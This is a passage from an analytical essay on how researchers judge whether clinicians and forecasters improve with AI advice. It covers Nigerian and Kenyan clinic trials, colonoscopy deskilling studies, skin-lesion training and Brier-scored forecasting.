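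Asking patients how they feel has a different weakness. In the 2025 study, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3 per cent of those whose clinicians did not said about a week later that they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be chance, and more than 60 per cent of patients did not respond. Patients were less likely to seek further care elsewhere if a physician had judged their medicines inappropriate (7.9 per cent) than if they had received only appropriate medicines (12.3 per cent). Some patients evidently wanted a drug they did not need and looked for it elsewhere when the clinician declined to prescribe it.

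Fourteen days is also too short to show some of the most valuable corrections. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert she would have sent him home. He might well have recovered from the cold within 14 days, and his treatment would then have counted as a success.

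## Medical decisions checked against examinations, laboratory tests and tissue

Treatment failures were too rare in the Kenyan trial to show whether the tool helped patients. A laboratory test, tissue sample or second examination can check a decision sooner and for more patients. These checks depend on someone's opinion to different degrees, and each misses things.

### What can count as the right answer

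Later outcomes, such as whether a patient develops cancer, depend least on opinion. But serious outcomes are rare and take time to appear, and many things besides the decision affect them. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. An *interval cancer* is one that appears after a colonoscopy and before the next one is due. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that AI-assisted colonoscopy was associated with nearly half the earlier rate of interval cancers in US health records. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, the analysis compared patients from 2015–2019 with patients from 2022–2025, with more than 1.5 million in each group. Other improvements between those periods,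 such as better cameras, could therefore explain part of the difference.

A pathologist may have to use judgement to classify a growth under the microscope, but can do so without knowing the AI's assessment. The main weakness of tissue results is that somebody first has to take a sample, so they can confirm what a doctor found but reveal little about what the doctor missed. Similarly, a clinic that tests only the patients it already suspects of having a disease will have few missed cases in its records. Tests are also sometimes wrong, and when a disease is rare, false positives can make up a large share of the positive results.

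A second clinician who examines the patient can notice what the first one overlooked or left out of the notes. But the second clinician's judgment is still an opinion, and clinicians who compare someone else's plan with their own may count every difference as a mistake.

Experts who only read the notes are the easiest to recruit and may be better qualified than anyone at the clinic, but they can't see anything that wasn't written down. If an AI gave its advice from the same notes, it lacks the same facts, and both may approve a plan that someone in the room with the patient would have rejected. If the experts also see the AI's output, their verdict is also subject to incorporation bias.

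### Two versions of each plan

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) applied three of these checks to the same decisions. They worked with 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and are often the only staff in rural public clinics.

A health worker questioned and examined each patient and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment. A language model read the draft and returned advice, and the worker wrote a revised version. Neither version affected the patient's care. A physician then saw the patient independently and provided the treatment, and research staff offered extra tests to patients with certain symptoms. After the test results came back, the physician rated both of the worker's versions without knowing which was which. Both versions came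 from the same worker and concerned the same patient, so the comparison doesn't depend on two groups of clinicians or patients being alike.

The study covered 660 patients. In the first weeks, physicians always saw the original version of each plan first because of a software error. Physicians tended to be harsher on whichever version they read first, so the error would have favoured the revised plans. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used physicians' ratings only for the 491 patients seen after they fixed the error, and have ratings for 450 of them.

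Following the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, the diagnosis for 41 per cent and the tests for 33 per cent. For 95 per cent of patients, they said the model had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model for only 0.5 per cent of patients, but reporting one meant extra paperwork, and in a final survey more than half agreed that the model's answers had contained errors.

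The table shows the percentage of original plans that each judge faulted, with the change in percentage points after the model's advice in brackets.

| Judge | Any error | Short-term harm | Long-term harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64.2 (−0.9) | 52.4 (−1.8) | 8.6 (−0.9) |
| GPT-5, same patients | not rated | 95.9 (−1.1) | 57.2 (−2.0) |
| On-site physicians, 59 selected patients | 93.2 (−3.6) | 90.5 (−5.0) | 47.1 (−6.5) |
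| Academic reviewers, same 59 patients | 63.4 (−15.8) | 50.0 (−12.5) | 20.1 (−8.4) |

Only the changes that the academic reviewers found are statistically significant. The on-site physicians saw small improvements in some parts of the plans. The share of plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 percentage points and the share with missing care instructions fell by 2.2, but tests of little use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

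### Why the academic reviewers saw more improvement

The academic reviewers were three doctors at a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, and two of them rated each patient's plans from the written record. The researchers had chosen the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two versions very differently. If some of the harsh ratings were accidents, the revised plan would tend to look better by comparison, so the selection should have enlarged the benefit that the on-site physicians reported. The academic reviewers still reported a much larger benefit.

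With so few patients, chance could just barely explain the 12-point gap between the two estimates for errors. The judges' preferences differ more clearly. Academic reviewers judged the revised plan less harmful 25 points more often than the original, while the on-site physicians did so 7 points less often.

The researchers read through the cases and traced the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. They had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble. But in the paper's sample response, about a patient with a painful leg joint, the model first advises rechecking a reading of 163/107 and treating it if it stays high. The academic reviewers gave much more credit for changes of this kind than the physicians did.

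A patient's record includes a blood pressure reading but is much less likely to show whether the patient would take tablets every day for years, or had come about something more pressing. A reviewer and a model that both work from the record can therefore overrate the same advice, even if the reviewer has never learned anything from a model. Replacing a model judge with human reviewers doesn't remove this shared error. The Kenyan physicians who rated visits also worked from records, so their ratings have the same weakness.

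But the academic reviewers may have been right. They had four years of postgraduate training, and Abaluck and colleagues suggest that they may have understood future risks better than the on-site physicians. They also knew more than the model did, because they had the physician's notes and all the test results. High blood pressure does most of its damage over years, and a physician dealing with today's complaint might undervalue treating it. The on-site physicians may have judged from talking to the patient that the treatment wouldn't work. To find out who was right, researchers would have to follow such patients for years.

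The on-site physicians' ratings have other limits. The physicians had seen the patient and may have known things missing from the worker's notes, which probably made both versions look worse. The blinding was also imperfect. Of the physicians who guessed which plan had been revised, 58 per cent were right, and they rated a plan more favourably when they believed the model had helped with it. Adjusting for these guesses barely changed the results.

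GPT-5's estimates for the 450 patients were close to the physicians' and did not inflate the benefit, which is a counterexample to the idea that model judges always favour work done with a model's help. GPT-5 could hardly have shown a reduction in short-term harm, because it predicted harm from 96 per cent of the original plans, and a plan that improved but remained somewhat harmful counted as unchanged. There was more room to show a reduction in long-term harm, where the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 3. GPT-5 was also a different model from the one that gave the advice, so the study doesn't show how a model would rate the decisions of people it had advised.

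### Tests for three diseases

The laboratory results are independent of both groups of doctors. Research staff offered a malaria test to patients with a recent fever, a urine test to women and girls with urinary symptoms, and a blood test for anaemia to adults with symptoms such as lasting tiredness. The table shows how many patients with each result would have had the test under each plan.

| Disease and result | Patients | Original plan | Revised plan | Physician's plan |
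|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, positive | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria, negative | 560 | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary infection, positive | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Urinary infection, negative | 339 | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia, positive | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anaemia, negative | 400 | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The advice changed the number of detected cases by one for each disease. It spared 22 patients an unnecessary malaria test but added 36 negative tests for the other two diseases. Fifteen cases of malaria are too few to reveal a modest effect. The anaemia result is more informative, because the original plans missed 45 of 49 cases and the revised plans still missed 44. The researchers had instructed the model to recommend tests only when they were critical, which may have limited how much its advice helped.

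In the one malaria case that dropped out, the worker did not follow the model's good advice to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

The table also shows why it matters who chooses the tests. The on-site physicians ordered an anaemia test for only 4 of the 49 patients who turned out to have an abnormal result, so their plans evidently can't be treated as the correct answers either. A study that used only the tests physicians ordered would have missed nearly all the cases the health workers missed and made the workers look far better than they were.

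Even with this wider testing, Abaluck and colleagues counted patients without symptoms as negative without testing them, and some patients with symptoms declined the test. The results were similar when the analysis included only people who had taken the test. False positives are harder to rule out. If the malaria test were wrongly positive for 2 per cent of healthy people, it would produce about 7 false positives among the 382 patients who took it, nearly half of the 15 positive results.

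Treatment for the three diseases didn't clearly improve. Treatment was wrong or wrongly withheld in 7.4 per cent of cases under the original plans and 7.0 per cent under the revised plans. Most workers had written that they would treat only if a test came back positive, which kept mistakes low from the start. The workers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew that researchers were watching, and their plans reached no real patient.

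The advice itself is part of the explanation. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient. Of these, 53 per cent would have moved the worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's, 35 per cent would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58 per cent of those brought their plan closer to the physician's. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful advice, and much more like the blind follower in the earlier scan-reading example than the selective learner. However, GPT-5 classified the recommendations, and the physician's plan is an imperfect standard.

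The study measures the advice's effect on a single plan, so it can't show what the workers learned. Each worker saw between 25 and 40 patients and may have written better first drafts by the end. That would have improved both versions of a plan, so comparing the two wouldn't show the learning.

### Colonoscopy once doctors are used to AI

Colonoscopy lets researchers check doctors' unaided skill against tissue. An *adenoma* is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure.

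Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking possible polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was used. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In about three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies performed without the AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them.

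On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which was also lower than before the AI was introduced, though not significantly. In a trial run only in those later months, the AI would have appeared to raise the rate by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, if doctors in the comparison group had grown used to it.

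The lower rate on both kinds of day could also mean that the patients had changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31 per cent lower than before. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy. The study also had no centres without AI for comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the season as another possible explanation.

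Five of the nineteen doctors also account for about two-thirds of the fall. Detection dropped by 15.1 points among these five, all women, and by 2.9 points among the fourteen men. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand had the largest drop, as one would expect if that rate had been partly luck.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. That would be sensible while the AI is available, but it doesn't help patients examined without it. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

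Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
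|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. The apparent lasting gain in their later rate disappears once the analysis allows for which doctors performed the colonoscopies (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent interval 0.79 to 1.34). The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last period, which raised the group's average. Among the experienced doctors, the interval for the change after AI excludes a fall as large as the Polish one.

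Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies, so the loss was probably in smaller growths, many of which the Norwegian measure excludes. The Norwegian measure also uses the doctor's estimate of size instead of a pathologist's report, so a doctor who overestimates sizes will score higher.

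*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. Improvement from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

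In the Japanese data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and more large adenomas. A letter about the data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), interprets this as a sign that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. But the patients weren't randomised, and a randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found about the same number of advanced adenomas with and without AI. The extra adenomas found with AI in that trial were mostly tiny. A pathologist can confirm from the tissue that each of them is an adenoma, but that doesn't show that removing them prevents cancer.

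In another letter in the Polish study's correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current systems don't warn the doctor when part of the bowel wall has stayed out of view. If an AI with this limitation graded these doctors from the video, it also wouldn't mark them down for skipping the hard-to-see folds. Tissue samples wouldn't reveal the omission either, and only a second examination or a later cancer could.

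### What students learned from a skin-lesion classifier

In an older study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), people learned something from an AI and did better on their own. The researchers trained an image classifier to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Earlier work had shown that such classifiers beat human experts at recognising pigmented actinic keratoses, patches of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous. To find out why, the researchers mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the classifier's answer. For this diagnosis, it relied unusually heavily on the skin around the lesion.

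That makes medical sense, because the skin around an actinic keratosis always has sun damage. People tend to look only at the lesion, so the researchers taught medical students to check the surrounding skin. Among 189 students, correct diagnoses of pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5 to 47.3 per cent. The researchers scored the students on the correct diagnosis rather than on agreement with the classifier, which was right only about 80 per cent of the time on a standard set of images.

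A student who has learned this rule might start to see actinic keratoses wherever there is sun damage, and so misdiagnose other lesions. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler report in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* that the students' overall accuracy on pigmented lesions also improved, which suggests that any such errors didn't cancel out the gain. They compared the same students before and after the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

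The students learned a reason that their teachers could check against what doctors know about sun damage. This gave them some protection against the classifier's mistakes, which people who only saw its answers didn't have. In another part of the study, the researchers secretly replaced the classifier's correct answers with random wrong ones. Doctors at every level of experience, including those with more than ten years' practice, then did worse than they had alone.

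Skin-lesion AI has improved considerably since 2020, and researchers have continued to test it with human readers. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes a later experiment on the same Vienna training website, in which 41 people diagnosed lesions from a pool of 1,511 images. The experiment tested how well people worked with a newer model, but not how well they performed once they no longer had it.

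## Forecasts scored against events

Forecasting has the cleanest independent ground truth of any field in which people learn from AI. Whoever writes a forecasting question specifies in advance what will count as a yes, and the event, such as an election, then settles the answer. Neither the forecaster nor an AI that gave advice can change the result except by influencing the event itself. By contrast, a laboratory can check a doctor's diagnosis only after somebody decides which patients to test.

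One event says little about one forecast, because things with a 70 per cent chance fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

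The score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is $q$, a forecaster who states $p$ can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on what she states, so she does best by stating the chance she believes is right. If the score were the plain distance between $p$ and $o$, someone who believed the chance was 70 per cent would do best by stating 100 per cent instead.

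### Closer to the model and no closer to the truth

Suppose a person puts an event's chance at 40 per cent, a model's forecast is 80 per cent, and she revises hers to 60. Her squared distance from the model falls from 0.16 to 0.04, but her expected Brier score may have improved, worsened or stayed the same, depending on the event's true chance.

| True chance | Expected Brier score at 40% | Expected Brier score at 60% | Improvement | Apparent improvement, scored against the model |
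|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

The two measures agree only if the model is exactly right, but a forecaster can also gain from a model that is wrong. Suppose the true chance is 60 per cent and the model's forecast is 80 per cent. A forecaster who starts at 40 per cent and moves halfway towards the model reaches the correct figure.

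### Forecasting with an assistant

In an early large trial of forecasting with chatbots, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 for six forecasts, all of which resolved by the end of December. The answers were numbers, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, so the researchers measured absolute error instead of Brier scores. They divided the errors on each question by the spread of errors in the control group.

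Each participant got one of three chatbots at random. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo. One of these had instructions to forecast like a *superforecaster*, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and the other to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. The third, given to the control group, was a much weaker model that would not forecast.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
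|---|---|---|
| Weak model that gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Instructed to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Instructed to forecast badly | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The good assistant cut the average error by 24 per cent and the bad one by 28 per cent. When the researchers asked both assistants directly, the bad one was further off on every question. Its forecast of migrant arrivals was nearly six times the actual number, while the good one's was 20 per cent too high.

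The bad assistant did as well as the good one because of a single question, which asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Some participants seem to have given Bitcoin's price instead, a far smaller number. The bad assistant's users gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer. Without that question the good assistant was clearly better, though Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

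The bad assistant still helped, perhaps because, as Schoenegger and colleagues suggest, discussing numbers with a chatbot makes people think harder. A more ordinary explanation is that untrained people sometimes guess wildly, and they can learn the rough size of the answer from even a poor estimate. Some raw errors were so large that the researchers trimmed the extremes in every group. People also didn't simply copy the assistants' estimates. For the number of commercial flights, the bad assistant's estimate was 46 per cent too high and the good one's was 4 per cent too low, yet the bad assistant's users made smaller errors. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell from it whether either assistant was better than none.

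A smaller trial suggests that the scores of people using AI can vary widely with how they use it, which an average would hide. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) analysed 77 people who forecast live questions from Polymarket, a betting site where prices serve as probabilities. With Brier scores multiplied by 100, people without AI scored 14.7 and the models alone averaged 5.5. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. Those who mostly adopted its answer scored 10.4, those who used it to check their own earlier guess scored 31.7, and those who reasoned back and forth with it scored 3.8.

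The last two groups had nine people each, and Ming formed them after the event, so the styles may reflect who the people were. Overall, the 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than those without it and much worse than if they had submitted the models' forecasts. The data also look odd. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score below zero, but a squared error can't be negative. The scores of people without AI typically lie within about a point of their average, but each team answered only ten randomly drawn questions, so luck alone should have spread the scores more widely. Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one.

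### After the assistant has gone

Both trials measured people while they had the AI available, so neither shows whether anyone became a better forecaster. In a side experiment, Ming gave 30 other people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Those who would otherwise have adopted its answer scored 14.9, the same as people working alone, so the group that adopted answers probably did better because of the answers.

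The closest evidence on practice comes from people judging pictures rather than future events. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous. They first learned from the true answers, then practised with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time, and finally judged new cells alone. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were closer to 50 per cent than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match that accuracy, so most were close to 0 or 100 per cent. The third saw only the AI's verdicts.

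The Brier score splits into parts that show what people learned:

$$B = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + \text{base-rate uncertainty}$$

The Brier score is calibration error minus discrimination, plus a term that equals 0.25 when half the cells are cancerous. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies, and discrimination measures how well a person separates cancerous from non-cancerous cells. In the group with the cautious AI, calibration error began at 0.063 and discrimination at 0.058, which gives a Brier score of about 0.255. These people classified 70 per cent of cells correctly, but they were so overconfident that they would have scored about as well by answering "50 per cent" every time.

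After practice, their calibration error fell to 0.041, while the other two groups' hardly changed. All three groups became about 3 points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. People exposed to the cautious AI had mostly learned to give less extreme answers, and the spread of their answers became more like the AI's. Measured against the true labels, this convergence was an improvement, and people learned less from the AI whose probabilities were more accurate. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) likewise found that people who had AI help while training in cancer diagnosis were later better calibrated without it. It is unclear whether such habits carry over to forecasting elections or prices, because nobody can learn about elections from a thousand labelled examples.

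### Models against the best forecasters

How much people stand to gain from a model's forecasts depends on how good the forecasts are. In 2026 the best AI systems drew level with top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same live questions. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is

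$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{AI team's probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right)$$

so a negative score means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a higher probability. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, far too small a gap to distinguish from zero. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, as *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, so the AI team can't have caught up by copying them. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems, AI held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

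ForecastBench, another continuous test, gives a similar result with more complications. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison needs a correction for difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the question, fairly objects to comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old human results.

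Half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who simply repeated that price would score 70.9, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. On market questions, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than that. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6. Anyone who wants to measure what a person learned from a model likewise needs to compare the person's score with the score for repeating the model's forecast.

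### Questions nobody can wait for

The clean ground truth disappears when the answer is decades away. Researchers then score forecasts by their distance from some reference forecast, such as a crowd's average, an expert panel's or a model's, and the circularity returns. If the reference is $x$, then

$$(p-x)^2 = (p-q)^2 + (x-q)^2 - 2(p-q)(x-q)$$

The first term is the forecaster's own error, and the second is the reference's, which is the same for everybody. The third rewards errors in the same direction as the reference's. If the forecaster has never had contact with the reference and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the third term averages out over many questions, and even a mediocre reference ranks people correctly. In the earlier example with a true chance of 50 per cent, the person's own error was 0.01 both before and after she changed her forecast. The third term went from +0.06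 to −0.06, which accounts for the entire apparent gain.

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*, grades forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on. In a test on questions that did resolve, people under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people paid by a rule like the Brier score, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

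That result is encouraging, but it comes from one study. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, points out that the study's set-up was closer to predicting a separate reference group than to two groups predicting each other. The second study in the original paper used questions whose outcomes nobody can observe, so it demonstrated the method without testing its accuracy.

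The method also dates from before chatbots were common. A forecaster who has to guess other people's answers may now find it easiest to give the most popular model's answer, since the others can use it too. Agreement would then be high whether or not the model was right. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one AI system gave 7 per cent on a question that will resolve in 2040, another gave 8.8, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. This agreement makes a careless mistake less likely, but it is weak evidence that 7 per cent is right, because all three probably reasoned from much the same public information.

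Short-range results offer limited help in choosing a reference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 against 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so these results give no reason to prefer either as the reference for the distant future. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes people whose forecasts of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 moved closer together after they saw a trial's results and each other's forecasts. The trial gave them real evidence, but the forecasts may have converged partly because people deferred to each other.

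Developers face the same choice when they train forecasting models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes rewarding a model for matching market prices, which are constantly available, instead of waiting for outcomes. Prices are less noisy than single outcomes, but they contain traders' errors, which the model may also learn.

### When a crowd consults one model

Averaging many people's forecasts works because their mistakes partly cancel. If each person's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of an average of $n$ people has variance

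$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

As with a panel of model judges, adding members shrinks only the second part.

Suppose 100 people make forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a correlation of 0.1 between any two people. A model's error has a standard deviation of 15 points and is uncorrelated with theirs. If everyone moves their forecast halfway to the model's, the correlation between people's errors rises to about 0.42.

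| | One person's typical error | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone forecasts alone | 20 | 6.6 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the model | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| Everyone forecasts alone, and the model then gets 16% of the weight in the average | 20 | 6.0 |

Each person's forecasts become much more accurate, but the crowd's combined forecast becomes less accurate because the model in effect has half the weight in it. A study that scores only individuals against events would correctly report their improvement but miss the crowd's decline. The same concern applies to Go professionals who play fewer different corner patterns, but in a forecasting crowd, less variety directly reduces accuracy.

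Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect. Without the Bitcoin question, their results matched the pattern in the table. Users of the bad assistant had smaller individual errors than the control group (0.47 against 0.67), but their group median had a larger error (0.28 against 0.15). With the question included, the same group had the best median of the three. The paper doesn't make clear whether the median figures are errors of the median forecast or medians of individual errors, and only the former would measure the crowd's accuracy.

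Consulting several models may not restore much independence. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 Metaculus questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. By the formula for effective judges, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But the 0.77 probably overstates their shared misjudgement. Spiro subtracts the outcome from each forecast, so chance in the outcome affects all three models' errors equally. By this measure, two forecasters who correctly gave a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads every time would have perfectly correlated errors. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) compared people and models directly. On a scale where 0 means unrelated mistakes, the models scored 0.86 and the people 0.39. Averaging raised the people's performance from 0.55 to 0.61 and the models' from 0.61 to 0.65.

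When people and the AI judge separately, their errors can still cancel out. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining their judgements across ten sets of decisions, most of them about medical images or online texts and one about rearrest. In the first, people saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and a second person broke any tie. The second method was more accurate in all ten sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. Part of the advantage may come from the extra person, who was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. The judgements were also not fully independent, as people and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong, and tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47 per cent of the time.

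Combining human and AI forecasts sometimes improves accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that combining an AI system's forecasts with market prices beat the prices alone, so the two must have made partly different errors. In a tournament on the success of new companies, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no benefit from combining the best human with the best model. Weak members can lower a team's score. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten.

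### Too few events, and some already known

Outcomes are a noisy measure even when they are fair. Suppose the person who moves from 40 to 60 per cent does so on every question, and the true chance is always 60 per cent. Her expected score improves by 0.04 per question, but her actual score on each question either improves or worsens by 0.20. She would need about 190 independent questions for an 80 per cent chance of showing the improvement. The Metaculus professionals answered 99 questions that counted in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' market forecasts on ForecastBench are scored on 57. Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too few questions. Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 participants, but one of their six questions reversed the comparison of the assistants.

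Related questions reduce the number further. Ten questions about one central bank's decisions may all depend on the same surprise. If the score differences on them correlate at 0.5, the ten questions carry about as much information as two independent ones. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason. Questions can also fail to resolve cleanly, and Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 that spring. The questions that resolve soonest are a skewed sample, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, so a good record on them may not extend to questions about the next decade.

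Old questions provide many outcomes at once, but a model may have read the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27 per cent of the Metaculus questions as probably leaked because all three models had answered them correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the best model's Brier score worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. That change overstates the effect of leaks, since the filter also removes easy questions that the models answered correctly without having seen the outcome, and the human crowd's score worsened too, from 0.084 to 0.100. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives leaks as a reason to distrust papers that claim AI beat superforecasters on past events. If a trial let people practise on old questions with such a model, its advice could also contain the answers. People would then seem to forecast better while they had the model, but gain nothing they could use on a new question.

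An accurate forecast may also fail to serve its purpose. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, while total sales fell. The bakery's accounts are a better test of its forecasts than the Brier score or any other measure of forecast error, which captures only part of their quality.
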